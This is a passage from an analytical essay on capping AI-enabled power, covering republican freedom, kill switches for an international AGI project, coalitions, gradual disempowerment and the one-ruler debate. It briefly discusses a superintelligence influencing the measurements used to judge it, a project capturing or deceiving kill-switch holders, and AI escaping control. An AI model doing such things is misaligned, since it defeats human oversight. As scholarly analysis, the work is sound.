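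Part of the problem is that judges might not be able to assess the AI's reasons. Rost separates two ways this can happen. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Outsiders could not inspect the program properly because its developer claimed it was a trade secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but it would not help in the second case, if a system's reasoning were so far beyond human minds that people could not follow it even with full access.

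This could weaken several checks at once. A central bank publishes its reasons, answers questions from legislators and can lose its leaders if it does badly. If one of these checks is weak, the others may make up for it. But all of them require overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing its job. Suppose that each check has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious breach. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is

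0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8 per cent. If they all fail together because nobody understands the system, the chance is 20 per cent, which is 25 times as high. The figures are invented, but they show why adding another audit might do little good if the new auditors are as baffled as the old ones.

Rost may go too far in concluding that non-domination under a permanent gap in ability calls for new theory. Andrea can control Bob without understanding how he thinks, as long as she knows whether he gave back the key too soon. Similarly, the townspeople can measure their river without understanding the project's AI, so a clause that limits how much water it takes is much easier to enforce than one that requires it to act for good reasons. Rost himself suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results.

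However, results are not always enough to judge by. Passing the tough-luck test depends on whether an impartial process would have chosen the same valley, which the town can't tell from the river's level. A much cleverer Bob might also talk Andrea into changing her instructions, and a superintelligence might be able to influence the measurements people use to judge it.

Auditors could do better if they had their own AI systems, independent of the project and powerful enough to check its work. Someone outside the project would then hold substantial AI-enabled power, so this would bring the world closer to what a cap requires.

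### Who holds the switch

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), another tentative note, proposes a charter for a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass most decisions alone and to block any decision. But major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members.

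Physical safeguards would back these rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all of them would have kill switches that the leader of any founding member could use. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and divide them among the founding members, so that decrypting them would require six members to agree. Forethought includes these measures in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once AGI exists. If they worked, the other members would rely on the hardware instead of American goodwill, though half of that hardware would be on American soil.

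The number of members needed to operate a switch also matters. If *k* out of *n* holders must agree to shut the project down, then the project can protect itself by capturing or deceiving

*n* − *k* + 1

of them. With nine holders, it would have to win over all nine if any one of them could act alone, seven if three had to agree, and only four if six had to agree. A low threshold therefore makes the project easier to stop. But it also lets one reckless government cut off everyone who depends on the project.

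Giving governments a kill switch over a dominant AI project raises the old problem of who guards the guardians. Kolodny objects to republicans that a body strong enough to check the state would itself dominate the citizens. Pettit replies that the people can check a government without being an agent that could turn on individuals. Similarly, drivers cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this gives them no plan for attacking cyclists together. A kill switch seems to fit Pettit's reply, since governments could use it to stop the project but not to take a valley's water. Once hospitals and power grids run on the project's AI, however, a government could also use the switch to steer the project, by threatening to shut it off unless the government got the water.

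Most of the world would have no switch. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise from members not to use it to violate their sovereignty. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control.

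Forethought also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies matters much more than moving from that coalition to the whole world, because the first step multiplies the number of people represented by about a hundred million and the second by only about ten. This is a reasonable argument about the variety of values that would shape the future. It does not address domination, because someone in Brazil or Nigeria has no more control over a project that represents 800 million other people than over one that represents a single ruler. Germans could be able to have the project's charter enforced, while Nigerians would depend on the project choosing to follow it.

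### Voters who agree once

Suppose instead that the whole world holds a referendum. The project promises cures, safety and a good income for all, but insists that nobody may ever revoke its power. The vote is free and well informed, and 80 per cent say yes.

Another example, from the republican tradition, is the slave contract, which Pettit uses to show that someone can enter a relationship voluntarily and be dominated within it. In Rome, a foreigner might agree to become a slave in return for being taken to live in the city. His consent may weaken his complaint that the master wronged him by accepting the bargain, but it gives him no control over what the master does next.

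Andrea's arrangement with Bob also limits her later choices, but she can have the key back in 24 hours. If she had told him never to return it, she would have lost control of the cupboard. A referendum that can't be repeated is more like that instruction, except that it covers nearly everything that matters in people's lives.

The 20 per cent who voted no have a stronger complaint. Rousseau thought that under the right conditions, outvoted citizens should conclude that they had been mistaken about what they wanted as members of the people. Pettit sees no reason why they should regard the majority's will as their own. After a century, hardly anyone who voted would still be alive. The voters' descendants could not be said to consent by staying, because they would have nowhere else to go.

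Defenders of the referendum might reply that ordinary constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them, and that some are very hard to amend. But a clause that protects free speech leaves new decisions to the living judges and officials who interpret and apply it, and citizens have some influence over who they are. The referendum would entrench an agent that keeps making decisions itself and that no one could replace. If people could regularly vote on whether to keep the project, most of this objection would disappear.

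Forethought's draft treaty is similarly interim. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Rome also limited its dictators, who took office in emergencies, to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. In the twentieth century, governments often kept emergency powers after the emergency had ended.

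A time limit on a dominant AI project could fail even if the project intended to respect it. Legislatures that saw how well the AI managed water might ask it to manage energy, and then hospitals. Rost points out that each of these decisions could be democratic, though together they would leave human institutions with very little to do. By the time of the vote on renewal, people might no longer remember how to run the hospitals without the project. Its opponents could then win the vote and find that ending the project would kill thousands of people. To keep the vote meaningful, people would need to maintain other ways of running essential services and practise using them, even while the project did everything better.

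## Ten powers, each under the cap: what domination remains

Under a cap of 10 per cent, ten actors, some of them states and some companies, could each hold a tenth of all AI-enabled power. In the worst case, they would divide the world between them. Each would take absolute control of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, and promise not to interfere with the other nine actors. Everybody would then have a master, as they might have had without the cap, even though nobody had broken it.

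### Shares and masters

Domination is a relation between agents. Whether one agent can interfere at will with another depends on how its power compares with whatever protects the other, and a share of the world total doesn't measure that. Say that an actor needs r units of power to override an ordinary person's protections. If the total is P and the cap is s, the actor may hold up to sP units, so the cap allows it to dominate that person whenever

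sP > r.

If P is 100 and s is a tenth, the cap allows the actor to hold 10 units. If AI progress raises P to 10,000, the actor may hold 1,000. The cap then protects people less than it did, unless their protections have also become a hundred times stronger.

Even a tiny share of power can be enough to dominate others. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in Ukraine through the 1990s because maintaining them was his hobby. Gaus thought it absurd that people who had never heard of the general would become freer when he gave the missiles up. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that they would, because the general could have launched a missile whenever he liked and no institution was monitoring him. On this view, such cases reveal gaps in a society's protections. The general would have been far below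 any plausible cap on military power.

A cap might also give people more masters. If the ten actors are companies whose systems reach everywhere, one might be able to freeze a woman's bank account while another reads her messages and a third decides whether she can travel. The companies might obstruct one another, which would help her, but the cap does nothing to ensure that.

Even the ten powers may dominate one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally matched gunslingers in a lawless place. Whoever draws first can kill the other, so Schmidt thinks they dominate each other despite being equals. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that they do depend on each other's arbitrary will, but that domination is a complaint about unequal status. On either view, the gunslingers' equality does not protect unarmed people who live on the same street.

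So a cap is not sufficient for non-domination. It isn't strictly necessary either, since people could control an actor with 60 per cent of AI-enabled power through an enforced charter. But their control might not last if the actor became stronger than everyone who could enforce the charter.

### Any six of the ten

Now suppose that good laws keep each of the ten in check. A group of them might still be too strong for the law. If their powers simply add up, any six outweigh the other four. Counting the possible groups of six, seven, eight, nine and ten members gives

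210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 386

majority coalitions. Six actors that took orders from a common command would presumably count as one actor with 60 per cent, and would break the cap. It is harder to know what to say about coalitions that could form but haven't.

This is a version of what the political theorist Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem. Whatever someone wants to do, some group of other people could stop her by acting together. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the problem is fatal to Pettit's theory. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two of them can. In one version, the first master is eager to interfere and the other two are too kind to join in, so the slave plainly depends on their goodwill. In the other, all three are kind. Only the first master's intentions have changed, and it still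 makes sense for the slave to stay on good terms with all three. Simpson concludes that the three dominate him jointly, though none does so alone.

Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers in India lynched people for this. If all the villagers reject caste, the Dalit is much safer, but only because the villagers' convictions have changed. Pettit denies that a master's good character can free a slave, so Simpson thinks Pettit must also deny that the villagers' good character frees the Dalit.

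Simpson argues that Pettit can't escape this problem by denying that people have joint power before they join forces. Pettit needs them to have it, because he relies on citizens to keep the state in check by being ready to resist it together, although they have no organisation that could make decisions for them. Their power is like that of holidaymakers on a beach who could save a swimmer by forming a chain but have not yet formed one. Simpson concludes that everyone is unfree either way. If such groups have power, the people can check the state but can also gang up on any individual, and if they don't, nobody can check the state.

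Kolodny reaches a similar conclusion by asking, in a passage Pettit quotes, whether you would suffer interference if every other will, including those of companies and states, turned against you. Surely you would. As Icardi explains, Kolodny thinks republicans hold that any kind of will can dominate and that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. Kolodny takes the result as a reason to object to inferiority instead of domination.

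If Simpson and Kolodny are right, ordinary neighbours already dominate everyone and no limit on AI-enabled power could change that, so republicans have little reason to support a cap.

### What someone can do and what might happen

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that most groups that haven't formed can't act. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her together, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to attack her, they can't act together until each knows the other is willing and they have an obvious plan, such as a place to meet. Asking around is dangerous in a decent society, so they will probably never find each other. Lovett and Pettit say that a group dominates someone only if it is a "capable team", whose members would know if they shared a wish to interfere and would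 know how to act on it.

In their example of a capable team, a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where all the other customers are white. Everyone knows that if one of them orders him to leave, the rest will help force him out. They dominate him even if they let him finish his coffee. A stranger in an ordinary café may be surrounded by just as many equally strong people, but they have no such understanding.

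In his 2026 colloquium paper, Pettit explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or merely possible *that* an agent with this power will come to exist. You can object to an existing agent's power in itself, as the slave can object to his kind master's power. If the agent doesn't exist yet, you face only a risk, which should worry you in proportion to its probability. He illustrates the boundary with a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer only if each knows that the others would back him up.

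Kolodny replies that people's ignorance of their joint strength is hardly an external constraint on them, and that they will probably discover that strength. Pettit grants that they may, but says this makes future domination likely and doesn't show that domination exists now.

The idea of a capable team also supports Pettit's claim that the people can check a government without being able to turn on individuals. Civic groups and memories of successful protests help citizens resist an unconstitutional government. In a society with such groups and memories, people would probably condemn someone who tried to raise a mob against a neighbour.

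This is a good reply to the example of the Dalit. Once the villagers have rejected caste, a villager who changed his mind would find nobody to join him. But he would fail because the other villagers are decent, and nothing else would stop them if enough of them changed their minds and found one another. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on civic virtue, people's willingness to restrain themselves. Republicans can agree that everyone needs decent neighbours and still deny that the neighbours are masters. It is less clear how close to acting a group must be before it dominates anyone. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that republicans describe the protection it requires too vaguely for anyone to be sure.

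### Coordination in seconds

Lovett and Pettit's reply works for the jogger because her neighbours don't know one another's wishes and would take a risk by asking. But ten actors with advanced AI each know who the other nine are, and their AI systems could stay in constant contact and draft a joint plan in seconds. The actors might even be able to sound one another out safely, using a system that revealed a proposal only if both sides had made it.

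Lovett and Pettit admit that when there are only a few masters, two of them might easily find each other, and the slave would then have good reason to fear them. But they insist that the masters don't dominate him until they can act together. This distinction matters less as coordination gets faster. If the masters would need a year to find each other, the slave can spend that year looking for help, but if they need only a few seconds, he has no time to do anything useful.

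Ten actors with AI may count as a capable team even by Lovett and Pettit's standard. The members don't need a finished plan, as long as they know how they would get together to make one. A permanent channel between their AI systems would give them a way to do so. Lovett's more recent definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, also includes groups that are about to solve their coordination problems. Some of the 386 coalitions could therefore dominate people before their members had agreed on anything, and without breaking the cap. Regulators could ban shared command systems, but they could hardly forbid the ten from talking to one another, partly because the ten would have to cooperate to enforce the cap.

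A lower cap would make majority coalitions harder to form. Suppose that each actor invited to join a plot has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. With ten equal actors, a plotter needs five partners, and the chance that nobody exposes the plot is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent.

With a cap of 1 per cent and a hundred equal actors, the plotter needs fifty partners, and the chance falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. But if AI made negotiations discreet enough to cut the risk of each invitation to 1 per cent, the chances would be 95 per cent with five partners and 61 per cent with fifty. The figures are invented, and real plotters would start with the actors most likely to agree, but the example still shows that AI could undo much of the protection that comes from having many separate powers.

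Ordinary people could also use AI to organise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, and better tools for cooperation and bargaining. A population that could organise a general strike in an afternoon would be much harder to oppress, but it could turn on an unpopular minority just as quickly. Simpson calls it "a triumph of governance" when spontaneous group violence is unlikely. Lovett and Pettit agree, and add that governments can help by making it harder for people to cooperate in such violence. If AI makes every kind of cooperation easier, people's safety will depend more on what their neighbours are willing to do together, which is close to Simpson's point about civic virtue.

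### Nobody in charge

People could lose power even if the ten never conspire. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could be enough. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets its AI systems decide. A state that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind rivals that use AI instead. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it, but together they could leave institutions that don't need people.

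The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be rich and safe. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is, while a growing share of the economy serves purposes nobody chose. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs in a booming economy, for example because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

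Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about states with the example of governments funded by oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The example is suggestive, but oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are an imperfect guide to a state that needs hardly anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice what was happening and adapt their institutions.

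A cap might make gradual disempowerment more likely. A single ruler without rivals could keep human judges and officials without risk of falling behind, whereas each of the ten would have to worry about falling behind the other nine. Kulveit and colleagues think that measures to limit AI's influence will be much less effective if some countries refuse to adopt them. The ten would therefore need to coordinate, but their ability to coordinate also makes a coalition dangerous.

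All ten powers could gradually lose control of their AI systems without breaking the cap. The cap defines AI-enabled power as power that comes from controlling AI, so each could still have a tenth of whatever control remained.

Whether people in this situation are dominated is disputed. Some of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes does involve a master. If people no longer work and the state hands out the wealth AI creates, the state has economic leverage over them. It could also use AI to predict protests and shut them down. A republican can object to that state's power whether or not anyone planned it. But if even politicians can't steer the system, it is much harder to say who the master is.

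Lovett and Pettit hold that social structures dominate people only in a derived sense, by helping some agents to dominate others. Several theorists think structures can dominate in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Alex Gourevitch's work on the "labor republicans", critics of industrial capitalism who noticed that workers without land or tools could turn down any particular employer but had to work for someone. A worker is in this position before she has a boss, so no particular boss can explain it. Someone who had to get essential services from one or another of the ten powers would be in the same position. A cap would give her more providers to choose from, but she still couldn't refuse them all.

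William Clare Roberts finds a more impersonal kind of domination in Karl Marx. Business owners have to do whatever is most profitable, or competitors will drive them out of the market. This kind probably fits gradual disempowerment best, since competition constrains the ten powers as well as everyone beneath them.

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, applies her structural account of domination even to people with no particular master. In a sexist society, the norms disempower even a woman who avoids men, which Gädeke calls systemic domination. Individual men also have little control over those norms, but Gädeke does not count them as dominated, because the norms give them power. Her theory is therefore hard to apply to a world in which AI-run institutions weaken all humans alike, because there may be no group that gains power unless the AI systems count as one.

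Kolodny doubts that systemic domination is domination, because he finds it hard to make sense of domination without some person, group or thing that dominates. People who benefit from a structure may be unable to affect those it holds back, so he would call them a "dominant" group but not a dominating one. This seems right as a point about the word "domination". A market has no will, and calling it a master makes it harder to explain what is special about living under a tyrant.

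But people make structures, unlike the weather, and can sometimes change them. Those who lose influence to a system that nobody controls can complain to the legislators and company directors who could have kept people involved and didn't, much as Nora can complain about marriage law. Someone must still be able to act on the complaint, however, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of influence could become irreversible.

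### Keeping resistance possible

Courts, charters and elections protect people only if someone can act against a powerful actor that ignores them. If one actor is stronger than all the others together, nobody may be able to. When ten powers each hold 10 per cent of AI-enabled power, any two outweigh one that breaks the rules, and the other nine together hold 90 per cent. They could take in people fleeing from it, lend independent AI systems to auditors, or stop selling it chips. Making such responses possible is the cap's main contribution to freedom from domination.

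The nine may do none of these things. They might prefer a pact in which each ignores how the others treat their own people, as in the world divided into ten. The people under an abusive actor may also be unable to resist it alone, since a tenth of the world's AI-enabled power is probably more than enough to watch a population and break up its protests. To be free, they would need control over the actor that rules them, through votes and courts and perhaps through soldiers and officials who can still refuse an order. A cap cannot give them that control, though it can leave an outside actor strong enough to help them defend it.

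## One ruler with an obedient superintelligence: the welfare argument

Suppose one person, Ines, commands a superintelligence that does whatever she asks. She has no rivals, and the machine can keep her alive and in power for as long as she likes. Republicans object to her power whatever she does with it. A welfarist, who judges institutions by how well people's lives go, has to predict what she would do and compare that with what would happen if many people shared the power. The welfare argument could therefore support a cap or oppose one.

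### What could go wrong under one ruler

The philosopher William MacAskill makes preventing autocracy a priority in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. In a shorter companion post, *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, he points out that those who could spend the most on computing would have access to the best thinking. He doesn't think the world would be safe even under a dominant democracy, because that democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens.

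The simplest worry is that the ruler will be cruel or selfish, because people willing to lie and betray have an advantage in the struggle for power. A commenter on MacAskill's post doubts this would hold for an AI-enabled takeover, which might take less scheming and more technical foresight than past coups. The winner's values might then be no worse than average. That could be true of an AI developer, but heads of government, who account for most of the risk in nonplus's 23 per cent estimate, have already won power through conventional politics, where lying and betrayal help.

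A decent ruler could still make an enormous mistake. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could multiply faster than people and live in more places. If these beings can suffer and Ines decides that they can't, she could ruin most of the lives there will ever be. If other people held power too, some of them could give digital beings a refuge and keep arguing that they can suffer. Ines's critics would depend on her for everything, so they would have good reason to keep quiet.

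Her mistakes could also last. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could enforce a commitment indefinitely, so he suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living and one generation should not bind the next. This reasoning seems to fail if nobody dies. MacAskill answers that, over a long enough time, we should treat a person's later self as somebody else, which implies that Ines shouldn't bind even her own self a thousand years from now.

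### How many people should share power?

Concentrated power also narrows the range of values that shape the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, describes how people with different values could all do well by trading. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are blissful and wise. If most people care little about digital beings but could improve their lives using few resources, the few who care a lot could pay the majority to do it. Under Ines, the few could not make this trade because they would have nothing to offer her.

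Forethought's essay on moral diversity uses a simple model to estimate how many people should hold power. Most powerholders in the model are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and don't much mind what happens in distant ones. A few are "bodhisattvas", who have the right values and want to devote as much of the universe as possible to them. Others are "rivals", who want the same distant resources for something incompatible. A single bodhisattva could achieve a great deal, because easygoers would let the distant galaxies go cheaply. If p is the share of bodhisattvas in the population, the chance that N randomly chosen powerholders include at least one is

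1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one bodhisattva is 0.01 per cent with a single ruler, 0.1 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 10,000. Adding people eventually stops helping, because it adds rivals as well as bodhisattvas. It may also add a "destroyer", who would wreck everything. Forethought thinks it unlikely that anyone could do that alone, but if someone could, the best number of people would be about 10,000. The essay gives an overall range of 10,000 to a million, but suggests that the true figure is probably higher, partly because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power.

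These figures are mostly guesses, and the essay's range for bodhisattvas is from one person in four to one in a million. If the figures are roughly right, ten powers that each obeyed one person would hardly be more likely than Ines to include somebody with rare and valuable ideals. They would do better at challenging one another's views, since Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred powerholders. Ten democracies, however, would bring in millions of powerholders. The model therefore supports sharing power *within* states and companies at least as much as it supports capping each one's share.

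When people share power, they can use threats to extort each other, a risk that a single ruler avoids. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even if people carried out only a few such threats, the harm could cancel much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. They are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent this.

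MacAskill also gives an argument for a single decision-maker, although most of his essay favours spreading power. Suppose that the value of the future is the *product* of how well humanity handles five challenges, such as the treatment of digital beings and the division of space. Each gets a score between zero and one, with every score equally likely. If different people handle the challenges independently, the expected value is

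(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

If one person handles all five equally well or equally badly, it is

∫₀¹ x⁵ dx = 1/6,

which is more than five times as high, even though the average score on each challenge is a half in both cases. When one failure can spoil everything, it is better for the failures to come together. Ines could even score 28 per cent lower on every challenge and still break even.

MacAskill finds this intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record. The model also overstates the case for Ines, because its lowest possible score is zero and she could make the world worse than an empty one. Successes could also occur together without a single ruler, since people who shared good advice and corrected one another's mistakes might tend to get everything right or everything wrong.

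### The case for a single ruler

Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) gives a fuller defence of concentrating power over artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from history. Past rulers had to compete for power, and losing it could mean torture and death for them and their families, whereas Ines has nothing to fear. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than ill, and that secure power would let them act on this goodwill.

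Herd attributes most past cruelty to greed, competition and ignorance. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because they would have been much poorer without them, and rarely because they enjoyed it. Dictators have also made terrible decisions because their officials misled them. In the "Ryazan miracle", a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Ines could make everyone richer than a king while giving up almost nothing, and her superintelligence would tell her the truth if she asked. Herd's historical evidence is thin, however, since he says that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom comes from asking AI models.

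Herd also expects Ines to become a better person. Over decades or centuries she would hear her critics call her a tyrant, and would probably ask the machine whether they had a point. She could order it to flatter her, but she would know she had. Most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy, though her subjects might have to put up with a weekly festival in her honour for a thousand years. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10 per cent.

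Herd also argues against sharing superintelligence. An AI that can invent weapons and build better AI is dangerous in anybody's hands, so giving it to more people makes it more likely that one of them will use it to cause a catastrophe. Defence would have to beat attack in every area, because one failure might be enough. Preventing that might require constant surveillance of everybody, which would give the watchers the power that sharing was meant to break up. Herd doubts that a few rivals would be stable either, since each would be tempted to sabotage the others before they got ahead.

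He calls a single ruler at most the best of several bad options. He would rather slow down, or build AI that has good values of its own instead of AI that simply obeys. His preference for one ruler over wide access depends partly on the ruler's character and partly on the danger of AI escaping human control, which grows with the number of projects. Without that danger, he says he would be undecided between the two. He also thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than an individual, because one terrible member would matter less.

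### Objections from the debate

Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with a blogger who posts as cousin_it. They privately exchanged about ten rounds of drafts over a month, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's, and published when both were ready to stop.

cousin_it thinks that rulers treat people worse the less power those people have. Leopold II was good to the Belgians while his regime brutalised the Congolese. Herd's explanation is that Leopold wanted rubber, which Ines wouldn't need. But being useless to a ruler isn't safe either. The early United States had little need of Native Americans, cousin_it points out, and that did not protect them. This fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions have served people because they needed them. Ines might have so much land that she could easily spare some for everybody, but she might also design new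 creatures that she liked better than us.

A well-meaning ruler could still do harm, for example by imposing her religion on everyone or trying to "cure" gay people. Herd's argument relies on the AI giving her honest advice. cousin_it replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want the same from AI.

Other people questioned Herd's claim that Ines would improve. One commenter argued that people mostly grow through difficulty, and imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and matures only if they ask to. The commenter also thought Ines's values might depend on which ideas the machine presented to her, and that it could just as well lead her to Confucianism or Scientology as to Herd's generous outlook. Herd answered that her values wouldn't have to change. If she cares about people's wellbeing even slightly more than she wants them to suffer, she can tell the machine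 to make their lives better. This argument is simpler than the one in his essay, but it loses a safeguard because it relies on the values Ines has when she takes power.

Another commenter accused Herd of wishful thinking, arguing that someone who would torture people for a small profit is already evil and doesn't become good when the profit disappears. Herd replied that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that Ines would have no use for profit. He may be right that such a person would behave better amid plenty, but some things would still be scarce, such as admiration and getting one's way. A different commenter noted, and Herd accepted, that rich people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. If Ines wanted to be loved, she could try to earn it, or she could have the machine make people love her.

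cousin_it argues that if AI is shared, defences will improve along with weapons. Somebody's AI could cure a virus that somebody else's AI had designed, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. cousin_it also credits independence with ending the famines that killed many millions of people in India under British rule. A commenter objected that a single weapon with no defence against it would put everybody at the mercy of any small group that had it. The example of India doesn't answer this objection, because spreading political power among voters doesn't give each of them the means to build a weapon.

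The debate between Herd and cousin_it doesn't settle whether to cap AI-enabled power, because Herd mainly attacks wide access to the most dangerous AI and cousin_it mainly attacks rule by a few. Under a cap, ten or a hundred accountable institutions could hold the strongest systems and keep weapon designs away from the public. These institutions might still fight one another, as Herd fears, but a cap would not require arming every malicious individual.

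### How bad would a bad ruler have to be?

A simple sum shows how much depends on the worst case. Let a good outcome under Ines be worth 1, a world with nobody in it 0 and a terrible outcome −K. Suppose that shared power is worth 0.7, since it would bring more conflict and waste. These values are only illustrative. If p is the chance that Ines's rule turns out well, and it otherwise turns out terribly, her rule has the higher expected value only if

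p − (1 − p)K > 0.7,

which means that K must be less than (p − 0.7)/(1 − p). The table gives this limit for several values of p, along with the limits if shared power were worth 0.5 or 0.9.

| Chance that one ruler turns out well | Limit on K if shared power is worth 0.5 | If it is worth 0.7 | If it is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 95 per cent | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 99 per cent | 49 | 29 | 9 |

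Herd's range therefore allows opposite conclusions. If a terrible outcome is ten times as bad as a good one is good, and shared power is worth 0.7, a welfarist should prefer Ines if she is 99 per cent likely to rule well but not if she is 95 per cent likely to. Ten may be too low, because the terrible outcomes Herd has in mind include a sadist ruling for ever, and many people would not accept even a small chance of that for a somewhat better future.

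The value of shared power matters just as much. 80,000 Hours reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. A world of many powers might include a lot of ordinary tyranny, so comparing Ines with an ideal democracy could be misleading. That tyranny would lower the 0.7, though people living under it might be able to escape or outlast their rulers.

Treating shared power as worth a fixed 0.7 also leaves out its own chance of ending terribly. Call that chance c, and let g be the value of shared power otherwise. Ines's rule is then better if

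p − (1 − p)K > (1 − c)g − cK.

Suppose that p is 95 per cent and g is 0.8. If c is 2 per cent, Ines's rule is better only if K is below about 5.5. If c is 10 per cent, Ines's rule is better however large K is, because shared power is then more likely to lead to a terrible outcome. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome should therefore ask which arrangement makes it more likely, and might side with Herd.

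The comparison depends on what kind of catastrophe each arrangement would bring. A plague or war that killed everyone would score zero because it would leave an empty world, but a cruel ruler could keep people alive to suffer, which would score below zero. Most of the weapons Herd describes threaten death on a huge scale, so they lower the value of shared power without making it negative. Threats like Alice's could make it negative, because they could lead rival powers to create suffering on purpose. To use the sum against Herd, a welfarist has to show that such threats are less likely than a sadistic ruler, which nobody has done.

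### Does power corrupt?

Whether p is nearer 90 or 99 per cent, or much lower, depends largely on what power does to people. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt 2024) gives an explanation that conflicts with Herd's. Its title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that lets its owner dominate others, which wise characters refuse for fear of what it would do to them. Cotton-Barratt thinks that power corrupts mainly by insulating people from social pressure. Society rewards considerate behaviour and punishes inconsiderate behaviour, and because people find it hard to hide their motives, becoming considerate is often easier than pretending. Somebody with enough power no longer needs to do either. People also hide bad news from the powerful, whose picture of the world becomes distorted.

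Both mechanisms could be real, since secure power would free Ines both from dangerous rivals and from critics who could hold her to account. Herd thinks pressure from other people has mostly made rulers worse, while Cotton-Barratt thinks it has done much to make people good. Cotton-Barratt grants that someone with absolute power would no longer need to do unethical things to gain more of it, and he says his essay is deliberately one-sided.

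Experiments give some support to each of them. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had people play games for real money in which leaders decided everyone's pay. Leaders could take more for themselves in ways that shrank the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240, honest people behaved better at first, but power affected them too. No follower could overthrow a leader, so fear of rivals can't explain the result. However, the leaders had money to gain, and Herd argues that Ines would not.

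*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a result closer to Herd's view. Students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, at the risk of emptying it. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5. Among those who had written about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and students who cared a lot took about 5.5. Power seems to have amplified the character that people already had. But a short writing exercise is very different from ruling the world, and many experiments of this type have failed to replicate.

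Evidence from real governments suggests that a leader matters more when fewer people can restrain them. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths was largely chance, so changes in economic growth afterwards probably reflected the change of leader. The deaths of autocrats clearly changed growth, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, while the deaths of democratic leaders did not. Jones and Olken estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make a country about a third richer or a quarter poorer after 20 years. Concentrated power therefore seems to widen the range of outcomes, and this wider range makes a large K so important.

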